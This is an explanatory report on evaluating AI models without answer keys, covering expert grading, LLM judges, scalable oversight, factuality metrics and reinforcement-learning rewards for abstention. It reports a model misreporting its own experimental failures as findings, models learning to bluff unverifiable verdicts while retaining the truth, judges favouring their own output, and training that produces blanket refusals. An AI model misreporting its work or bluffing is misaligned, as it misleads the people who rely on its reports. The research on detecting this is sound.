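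Evaluation scores can still be inflated. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score by 1.5 points, the highest-scoring version will score almost 3 points above its true level. Developers also sometimes train models to the benchmark, much as schools teach to a test (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). And if the same judge scores a model in both training and testing, as GPT-4o-mini did in the medical rubric experiment, any trick that raised scores in training will also raise them in the test.

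### Grading against a professional standard

The most direct way to measure performance without an answer key is to have an expert grade a model's work as they would grade a colleague's. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried this with tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

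Epoch scored the results on the rubric items it would apply to an employee's work, so a score of 100% means it could safely hand the task over. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

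Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task, as Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmarks of easily graded tasks can miss a gap like this.

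A handful of tasks from one organization is a small sample, and the choice of tasks also affects the results. Before the October results, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test informative, but also makes it less surprising that no model passes the remaining tasks.

Results on two larger benchmarks show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. In GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare a model's work with a professional's. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with the professionals, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. In the Remote Labor Index, people also compare AI work with a paid professional's, but on freelance projects in fields such as architecture,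 animation and audio. GPT-5.5, a later model, matched or beat the professional on only 6.3% of these projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best system when the benchmark came out.

### Pass or fail, or partial credit

The scoring rule can change how much progress models appear to make, even when the tasks and graders stay the same. JobBench, a benchmark of 130 tasks from 35 occupations, focuses on duties that workers say they would like to delegate. In one task, a journalist has to check water-quality data against official guidance and monitoring reports. BestHub's *Why the Best AI Scores Only 45.9% on JobBench’s ‘Dirty Work’ Benchmark* explains that an answer earns points on a rubric only if it meets every one of the rubric's yes-or-no criteria.

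Under an all-or-nothing rule, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 11% of the time. If the rate for each criterion rises to 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time.

An AI safety researcher looked for this effect by asking 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the paper's experiment, a small network has to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two programs take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and both choose their moves by searching ahead through the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts.

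The number of requirements that models met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but pass-or-fail grading hid this progress. Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. GPT-3 went off track soon after starting the digit classifier, and GPT-4 Turbo left the hardest parts as empty placeholders. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two opponents cooperate.

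The researcher concludes that a task can look unverifiable because current attempts at it are so poor. In 2023, a checker would have found almost no difference between attempts, since all were far from correct, but the same 14 requirements later distinguished better attempts from worse ones. This is a good reason not to treat repeated failure as a lack of progress. But the experiment covers a single task, and the researcher could write the list of requirements because the paper already described what a correct result looked like, whereas nobody has such a list for a new research idea.

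Partial credit can also overstate a model's performance. The attempt with the missing minus sign might meet 13 of the 14 requirements, but its results would still be worthless. The count is useful for forecasting, but someone who wants to use the code needs to know whether it works.

### When a language model is the judge

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so most large evaluations rely on LLM judges. Developers validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with experts on a sample of work that both have graded. Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how high this agreement rate can usefully go. Notes published as *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling* report that, on complex professional work, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

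The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because two people choosing at random between two outputs would agree half the time. If one output in every pair is truly better, and the experts and the grader all make independent errors, 71% agreement between experts implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The grader's 66% agreement with the experts then implies that it is right about 75% of the time. If the experts share a bias, both estimates are too high.

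An overall agreement rate can also hide poor agreement in the cases that matter most. The same notes report that both rates were highest for less capable models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. The GPT-5-based grader also matched the experts' judgements less well on work from capable OpenAI models. A developer might validate such a judge on last year's models and then trust it on a new one, where it is less accurate. RAND, the American research institute, warns that LLM judges differ from experts particularly in specialized scientific and safety-critical fields, where experts are also hardest to hire.

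LLM judges have some well-known biases. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) lists preferences for answers in a certain position, long answers, positive language, and confident claims. In Epoch's November test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. A developer can reduce position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting only consistent verdicts. Length bias is harder to remove, because a longer biography may contain more useful information. The usual precaution against self-preference is to use a judge from a different developer, though that judge may share some of the same preferences if its training data was similar.

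Whether a developer can correct for a judge's mistakes depends on how they are distributed. Suppose system A really writes the better biography in 70 of 100 pairs, system B writes the better one in the other 30, and the judge is right 80% of the time. If its errors are random, it recognizes 56 of A's 70 wins and wrongly gives A another 6 of B's 30. It therefore records 62 wins for A. A developer who knows the judge's accuracy a can recover the true win rate w from the recorded rate o:

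$$w=\frac{o-(1-a)}{2a-1}=\frac{0.62-0.20}{0.60}=0.70$$

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies chance variation, so the developer needs about three times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge to get an equally precise result. If the judge's errors favour one system, the formula doesn't work, even though the judge is still right in 80 pairs out of 100.

| How the judge's 20 errors fall | Wins recorded for A | "Corrected" wins for A |
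|---|---|---|
| At random | 62 | 70 |
| All in A's favour | 90 | 117 |
| All in B's favour | 50 | 50 |

A figure of 117 wins out of 100 at least alerts the developer that something is wrong. The last row is more dangerous, because a tie looks plausible and hides A's large lead. The developer can repair the correction by measuring two accuracies, s for the pairs that A really wins and t for the pairs that B really wins:

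$$w=\frac{o-(1-t)}{s+t-1}$$

In the second row, the judge recognizes all of A's wins but only a third of B's, so s = 1 and t = 1/3, and the formula again gives 0.70. Estimating s and t requires expert labels on work from these particular systems. A new model that writes longer or more confident answers may change both numbers, and the developer then has to measure them again.

A panel of judges reduces only random errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. *All evaluations* describes Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, in which a panel of three judges grades each piece of legal work criterion by criterion and a separate check compares the work with the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material false claim gets no credit. This rule would have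 caught the invented letters in Hodgkin's biography, provided that the judges had a complete set of sources.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

For some questions, no single expert knows the answer, but several experts can each rule out some of the possible answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions, called *complementary labels*. The paper is part of research on *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that help people judge outputs they could not judge well alone.

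The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to one specialist's field. For every question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct option, and a "no" rules one option out. The evaluator calculates q̂, the share of the "no" questions on which the model did not choose the excluded option.

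This share overstates accuracy, because a model can avoid the excluded option and still choose another wrong one. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1), since the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the excluded one. If the model's true accuracy is A, the expected share is

$$q=A+(1-A)\,\frac{K-2}{K-1}=\frac{A+K-2}{K-1},$$

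and rearranging gives the estimator

$$\hat A=(K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2).$$

For example, a model that avoids the excluded option on 90% of four-option questions has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

Each exclusion carries less information than a full label. Matching the precision of n full labels takes (1 + (K − 2)/A) × n exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. At 70% accuracy with four options, it takes 386 exclusions to match 100 full labels. The number rises steeply for hard questions with many options. In one test, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, matching each full label takes 71 exclusions, but the researchers used only 15. Exclusions alone gave a very unstable accuracy estimate of 11%, compared with 19% from full labels.

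Results were better on medical abstracts, where exclusions gave 68.8% and full labels 70.4%. Yin and colleagues also combined the estimates from the two kinds of label, giving more weight to the less noisy one, which gave steadier results than either kind alone. They then used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better *workflows* (arrangements of prompts and model calls). The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each search method, the researchers reported the better of two versions of the score, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

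The researchers generated the exclusions in these experiments from known correct answers rather than collecting them from specialists, so the exclusions were never wrong. Real specialists make mistakes, and the estimator magnifies them. If 2% of the exclusions wrongly rule out the correct option, the estimate for a model with 70% accuracy falls to 66% with four options and to 50% with 16. The estimate also depends on random assignment. If specialists chose which cases to comment on, they might mostly exclude options that no competent model would pick, and the model would look better than it is.

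The method also needs a fixed list of options. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can be reframed to have one, for example by asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product whether a bug could come from their part. The question of Hodgkin's place in the history of science has no obvious list of options.

### Are changes of mind predictable?

He and colleagues propose a test that needs no answers at all, only a record of how a model's confidence changes as it reasons. It relies on a principle from probability theory, the *martingale property*: a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction in which new evidence will move their belief. If they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. For a belief that starts at probability p,

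$$\mathbb{E}[\,b_{\text{posterior}}-b_{\text{prior}}\mid b_{\text{prior}}=p\,]=0.$$

To test a model, the researchers ask it many questions. A separate LLM judge reads the reasoning and assigns a probability to the belief expressed at the start and another to the belief at the end. The researchers then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

$$b_{\text{posterior}}-b_{\text{prior}}=\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\beta_0+\varepsilon$$

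Here β₀ is a constant shift and ε is the variation the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the *Martingale Score*. Suppose a model moves from 80% to 90% on one question and from 20% to 10% on another. The slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. It is positive because the model became more convinced of whatever it already leaned towards, a pattern He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. A negative slope would mean the model tends to move away from its first opinion.

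They applied the test to forecasts of real events, to contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and to predictions of whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Entrenchment was widespread across models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, and across prompts and ways of reasoning. Where the researchers could check outcomes, as in forecasting, higher scores on the test went with less accurate final beliefs. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

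That link to accuracy is important because a positive slope can also come from a model that learns correctly but starts out too cautious. For example, a model might start at 60% on questions where its preferred answer is right 80% of the time. Good evidence will usually strengthen its first opinion, so its changes are predictable. But its final beliefs should then be more accurate, whereas He and colleagues found that entrenchment went with lower accuracy. Contested opinions have no outcomes to check, so for them the test cannot distinguish stubbornness from initial caution.

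The LLM judge can also distort the score. If it reads a polished conclusion as a sign of confidence, it will exaggerate the final beliefs and create a positive slope. Random errors in its reading of the starting belief make the slope more negative and may hide real entrenchment. The researchers got consistent results with several judges, so a quirk of one judge is an unlikely explanation, but the judges could all share a bias.

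A score of zero doesn't prove good reasoning either. A model that raises every probability by ten points violates the martingale property but has a slope of zero. A model that never updates its beliefs also has a slope of zero, so using the score as a training reward could teach a model to ignore all evidence.

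## Why is factuality used as a test case?

To test whether a method works without an answer key, researchers need at least one task where they can get the answers. They usually choose *factuality*, the degree to which the claims in an output are true. A false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact is a *hallucination*.

Factual claims have right answers, but checking them at every training step costs too much. Prasad and colleagues spent about $2,500 on roughly 360 training steps using a cheap signal read from inside the model. The same money would have paid for only 3 to 5 steps with a judge that searched the web. But a developer can train on the cheap signal and still afford to test the final model once with the judge.

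*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computed the training reward without any search, then tested the trained models against retrieved documents. This test can't catch errors that the reward and the documents share. The reward came from claims previously checked against Wikipedia, so an error in Wikipedia could pass both checks if the retrieved documents repeated it.

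Factual errors are also common enough that a test can show whether a method reduces them. If a fifth of a model's claims are false, a test of 1,000 claims will contain about 200 errors, and a method that halves them will stand out. If only one claim in 1,000 is false, the same test will contain about one error, which is too few to distinguish a good method from luck. Progress in mathematics and programming has not removed these errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with comparable models that lacked that training. On six sets of questions that call for long answers, the reasoning models' hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher.

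Reducing factual errors would be useful even if the method didn't carry over to any other task, because people already ask models about medicines and court cases.

### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Suppose a model writes that Hodgkin, "born in Cairo in 1910, shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Max Perutz and kept every crystal she ever grew". The sentence is partly true, so a single verdict on it would not be very useful. The standard procedure for checking such a sentence has three steps.

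1. A language model splits the text into *atomic claims*, each of which states one thing and makes sense on its own. Here it might list five: Hodgkin was born in Cairo, she was born in 1910, she received the 1964 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, she shared it with Perutz, and she kept every crystal she grew.
2. A program searches the web or a document collection for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model reads the evidence and labels the claim. Li and colleagues use three labels: supported, refuted and not enough information.

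The evidence supports the first three claims. It refutes the fourth, because Hodgkin was the only chemistry laureate of 1964. There is probably too little information to support or refute the claim about crystals. The answer's *precision*, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 3/5, or 0.6.

Two choices in this procedure affect the score. The first is how finely the model splits the text. If it had kept "born in Cairo in 1910" as one claim, two of four claims would have been supported, and the same sentence would have scored 0.5. This makes results from different splitters hard to compare. The second is how to score claims that lack evidence. Precision counts them the same as false claims, although Hodgkin may well have kept her crystals. This is reasonable for catching invented claims, but it also penalizes true statements about poorly documented people.

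Later work built on FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues covered more subjects with LongFact, a set of questions that GPT-4 wrote about particular concepts and objects, each meant to need several paragraphs to answer. The same year, Song and colleagues introduced VeriScore, which scores only claims that can be checked against evidence, so advice and opinions don't count as errors. Work from 2025 and 2026 also uses LongFact++, a larger successor to LongFact. Prasad and colleagues describe it as having about 20,000 prompts in eight domains: biography, science, medicine, history, geography, citations, law and general knowledge. They kept 999 prompts for testing.

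The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check one answer, largely because it works through the text step by step. Chen and colleagues ran the steps in parallel and reduced this to under five seconds, fast enough to use in training. They kept the original program for the final evaluation, partly to show that the model hadn't just adapted to one version of the checker. This is limited evidence, as they acknowledge, because both versions follow the same method and would make many of the same mistakes.

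### Why precision alone rewards saying little

A model can maximize its expected precision by stating only the claim it is surest of. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. An answer containing one certain fact already has perfect precision, so adding more claims cannot improve it. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on precision alone, its answers became much shorter and less detailed. Li and colleagues likewise found that models trained with FActScore as the reward gained precision but lost coverage.

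The natural remedy is to measure *recall* as well, meaning the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes. But nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts about Hodgkin. Wei's group avoided the problem by setting a target number of claims, K. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

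The last quantity, *F1 at K*, is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is low whenever either is low. It is zero when S is zero. With K = 20, four answers to the biography request would score as follows.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 20 | F1 at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with some errors | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Short and fully accurate | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
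| Long and careless | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| An accurate article about somebody else | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The short answer now scores half as much as the detailed one, despite having no errors. Whether this is fair depends on the subject. An answer about a Nobel laureate can easily include twenty facts, but only five may be recorded about an obscure person, and an answer that gives all five would still score 0.40.

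The last row shows that the score doesn't measure relevance. Chen and colleagues saw a milder case of this in early experiments, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

F1 at K can also reward claims that are probably false. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Suppose the model considers adding one more claim, which has a probability p of being true. This raises the expected score if

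$$\frac{2(S+p)}{T+K+1}>\frac{2S}{T+K},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{S}{T+K}=\frac{F_1@K}{2}.$$

The detailed answer scores 0.80, so adding any claim with more than a 40% chance of being true raises its expected score. For the short answer, a 20% chance is enough. F1 at K is a sensible way to compare finished models, but using it as a reward would teach a model to include guesses.

### Short answers and the reward for guessing

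Other tests use questions that each have a single fact as the answer, so the grader doesn't need to split the reply. The grader compares it with a reference answer and marks it right, wrong or not attempted. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

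Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it never saw. To estimate how many it never saw, they use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations occurring exactly once indicates how much is missing from the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

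This bound assumes the model is roughly *calibrated*, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished system, because a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers could move a model partway towards this behaviour in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages them from doing so.

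Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with probability p of being right therefore expects p points if it answers and none if it abstains, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises its expected score. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on them, gets 4 right and 36 wrong, and scores 64.

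| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 | −44 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the guessing model ranks higher despite its 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades answers with a rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

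They propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A threshold of zero brings back ordinary grading.

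Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold because the right amount of caution depends on it. A model given the threshold does best under any penalty for wrong answers by answering when its confidence is above that threshold. If the penalty isn't disclosed, a bold model will do better under some penalties and a cautious one under others. They also want to change the mainstream benchmarks, since one more hallucination test would do little to offset the many tests that reward guessing.

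The rule depends on the model's own estimate of its confidence. A penalty removes the reason to bluff, but a model that is 95% sure of a wrong date will still give it. The argument also assumes that benchmark scores strongly influence how developers train their models. That is plausible for companies competing on public leaderboards, but developers can also choose to value abstention for its own sake, and recent results suggest that some do.

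### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has published such results since November 2025, when it launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. Its main score gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which amounts to a threshold of 50% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions that models must answer without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The questions cover business, health, law, software, science and the humanities.

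The firm also publishes a *hallucination rate*, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort. This means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise abstained or answered in part, not that 59% of its answers were false.

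The share of all questions that the model answers wrongly is much lower than the hallucination rate. It equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. The table combines the figures above with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where figures were missing, we calculated them from the main score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

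| Model and effort setting | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Between 65% and 79% | 59% | Between 12% and 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | About 2% |

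Gemini 4 Argon abstains far more often than Claude Fable 5.2. Out of every 100 questions, Fable gets 31 more right than Argon and about 10 more wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable scores 67 and Argon 46. With a penalty of 3 they would be almost level, at 43 and 42, and with a penalty of 9 Fable would score about −29 and Argon about 30. But the instructions didn't state these penalties, and Fable might have abstained more often if they had. The comparison illustrates why Kalai and colleagues want explicit thresholds.

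A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%. The rate also depends on effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know, but the grader checks only the answer, so it can't tell a wrong guess from a firm false belief, and it counts a lucky guess as knowledge.

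Rates from different versions of the benchmark are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September 2026. A month later the model's rate was 4%, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed public questions and questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Rates varied widely within the older version. *AA-Omniscience*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81% and answered only 39% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

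Other organizations use the term "hallucination rate" for quite different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed to 2%. Comparing these figures with the 51% from Artificial Analysis would not show whether the model had improved.

### How factuality differs from other hard tasks

Factual claims are short, and a checker can usually judge each one separately. Hodgkin's birthplace can be confirmed without reading the rest of her biography, and the mistake about Perutz doesn't make the other claims false. An argument is harder to check in parts, because one bad inference can ruin the conclusion even if every other sentence is true. Medical advice can consist entirely of true statements and still harm a patient by leaving out a dangerous interaction between two drugs. Claim-level scoring misses serious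 omissions even in biographies. A biography of Hodgkin that correctly listed forty minor appointments but left out the Nobel Prize would have a perfect F1 at 20.

A judge can also settle most factual claims by consulting public sources, which other people wrote, usually before the model made the claim. No such sources show whether a new research plan will succeed, or whether a model believed what it told a user. A judge can look up the plan's factual premises, but must otherwise rely largely on the plan itself, which the model wrote.

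## How does reinforcement learning reduce hallucination?

Reinforcement learning can make a model hallucinate more or less, depending on which answers it rewards. In mathematics, RLVR usually gives "I don't know" a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer, which is the flaw that Kalai and colleagues criticize in tests. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem it can't solve. Six admit this, and two are guesses, one of which happens to be right. The average reward is 1/8. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so it reinforces the lucky guess and discourages each honest answer as much as the wrong guess.

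In 2025 Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao named the loss of caution caused by reinforcement learning the *hallucination tax*. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), they found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline unanswerable maths problems, and that adding such problems to the training, with a reward for declining them, restored the caution. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models on Song's unanswerable problems. MiMo-7B declined 40.6% of them and Qwen3-4B only 5.5%, but these scores don't show how often the models declined such problems before they were trained to reason.

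Longer answers don't fully explain why reasoning models hallucinate more. Chen and colleagues found that QwQ-32B made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart without reasoning training (27.3 against 21.9), and also more false ones. But DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than its counterpart (27.0 against 30.7) and still hallucinated more. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers trained these models for mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

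### When does a model learn to bluff?

Bottman and Oblomkov study rewards for verdicts that nobody can check. In one of their tasks, a model has to say whether a Python function has a bug. It can prove that a function is buggy by giving an input that makes the function fail, but no set of tests can prove that a function is correct. The model gets a reward of b whenever it answers "correct", and a reward of r when it answers "buggy" and gives an input that exposes the bug. The model can therefore always get b on a buggy function by bluffing that it is correct.

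Let p be the share of the model's attempted proofs that succeed. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each answer with the average for its group. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected rewards relative to that average are

$$A_{\text{bluff}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{honest}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

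Every mixed group therefore pushes the model towards whichever answer gets a higher reward, and the model should stay honest if pr/b is greater than 1. For example, with b = 0.6 and p = 0.77, r has to be at least 0.78.

The race in the title arises because p can change during training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with the same structure, starting slightly below the threshold, at pr/b = 0.95. In all four runs the model began to bluff, and its share of honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%. But its remaining honest attempts improved, which raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87 and pushed pr/b above 1. The share of honest verdicts then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, the model received r at random 77% of the time, regardless of its proofs. The average reward was the same at the start, but better proofs did not increase it,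 and all four runs ended with at most 1% honest verdicts.

Functions without bugs complicate the picture, because "correct" is the right answer for them. Training on them pushes the model towards the same word that it uses to bluff. Honesty rises from the start only if

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b}>1+\kappa,$$

where p̃ is the success rate on the buggy functions about which the model still wavers, and κ measures the pull from the correct functions. For the two code models, the payment had to be about twice the simple threshold. At pr/b = 1.25, one of them stopped reporting bugs altogether before recovering to 39% by step 100. Paying too much for bug reports also backfires. At pr/b = 3, the models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74%.

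Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward and cutting it once the model's proofs improve. On harder puzzles, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest at a reward level where the same model, trained without the initial large reward, fell to between 4% and 15%. After honesty collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still tell the two kinds of puzzle apart, so the model retained the distinction it had stopped reporting. A factuality judge that accepts invented letters because it can't refute them also rewards bluffing, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test such open-ended tasks. Their models were small, and many of the thresholds rest on one or two runs.

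### Paying for "I don't know"

The most direct remedy for the hallucination tax is to reward abstaining more than answering wrongly. Li and colleagues' TruthRL sets separate rewards for right answers, hallucinations and abstentions, which encourages a model to abstain when it is unsure. Under Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, a model penalized for wrong answers should abstain only when its confidence is below the threshold for that penalty.

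Training may not produce such a selective model. Bottman and Oblomkov used this kind of reward on grade-school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining give the same average reward if the penalty is about 2.3. With a penalty four times as large, the model abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which the rule would have it answer. Training had made the model abstain more in general rather than decide problem by problem, and once all eight answers in a group are abstentions, the rewards provide no signal to reverse this. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because practice had raised its accuracy enough for answering to give a higher average reward than abstaining.

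Wang and colleagues rewarded caution directly. On short questions, a right answer scored 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. On long questions, an answer scored 1 only if a judge found evidence for every claim, and it lost points for poor formatting and thin content. A quarter of the maths problems in training were unanswerable. In the version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning, training raised the share of unanswerable maths problems that Qwen3-4B declined from 5.5% to 74.2%.

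The extra caution had drawbacks. In LongFact answers, the share of accurate claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts refusals as correct. The trained model refused about 30% of the requests, so refusals probably account for most of the gain. The model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition also fell from 50.0% to 47.5%, although MiMo-7B's rose from 39.2% to 52.5% under the same training.

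### Rewarding accurate and relevant claims

In a long answer, a model doesn't have to choose between guessing and refusing, because it can leave out individual claims. To encourage this, Chen and colleagues used the reward

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\,y\succ y_{\text{ref}}\,],$$

where T is the number of claims and F is the number that web evidence supports. The last term adds μ if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Badly formatted answers earn −1.

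The extra 1 in the first denominator slightly favours longer answers, since one true claim earns 0.5 and 19 earn 0.95. With this term alone, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds the answer's current score, F/(T + 1). If 16 of an answer's 20 claims are true, that threshold is 76%, compared with 40% under F1 at 20, so this reward gives a model much less reason to guess.

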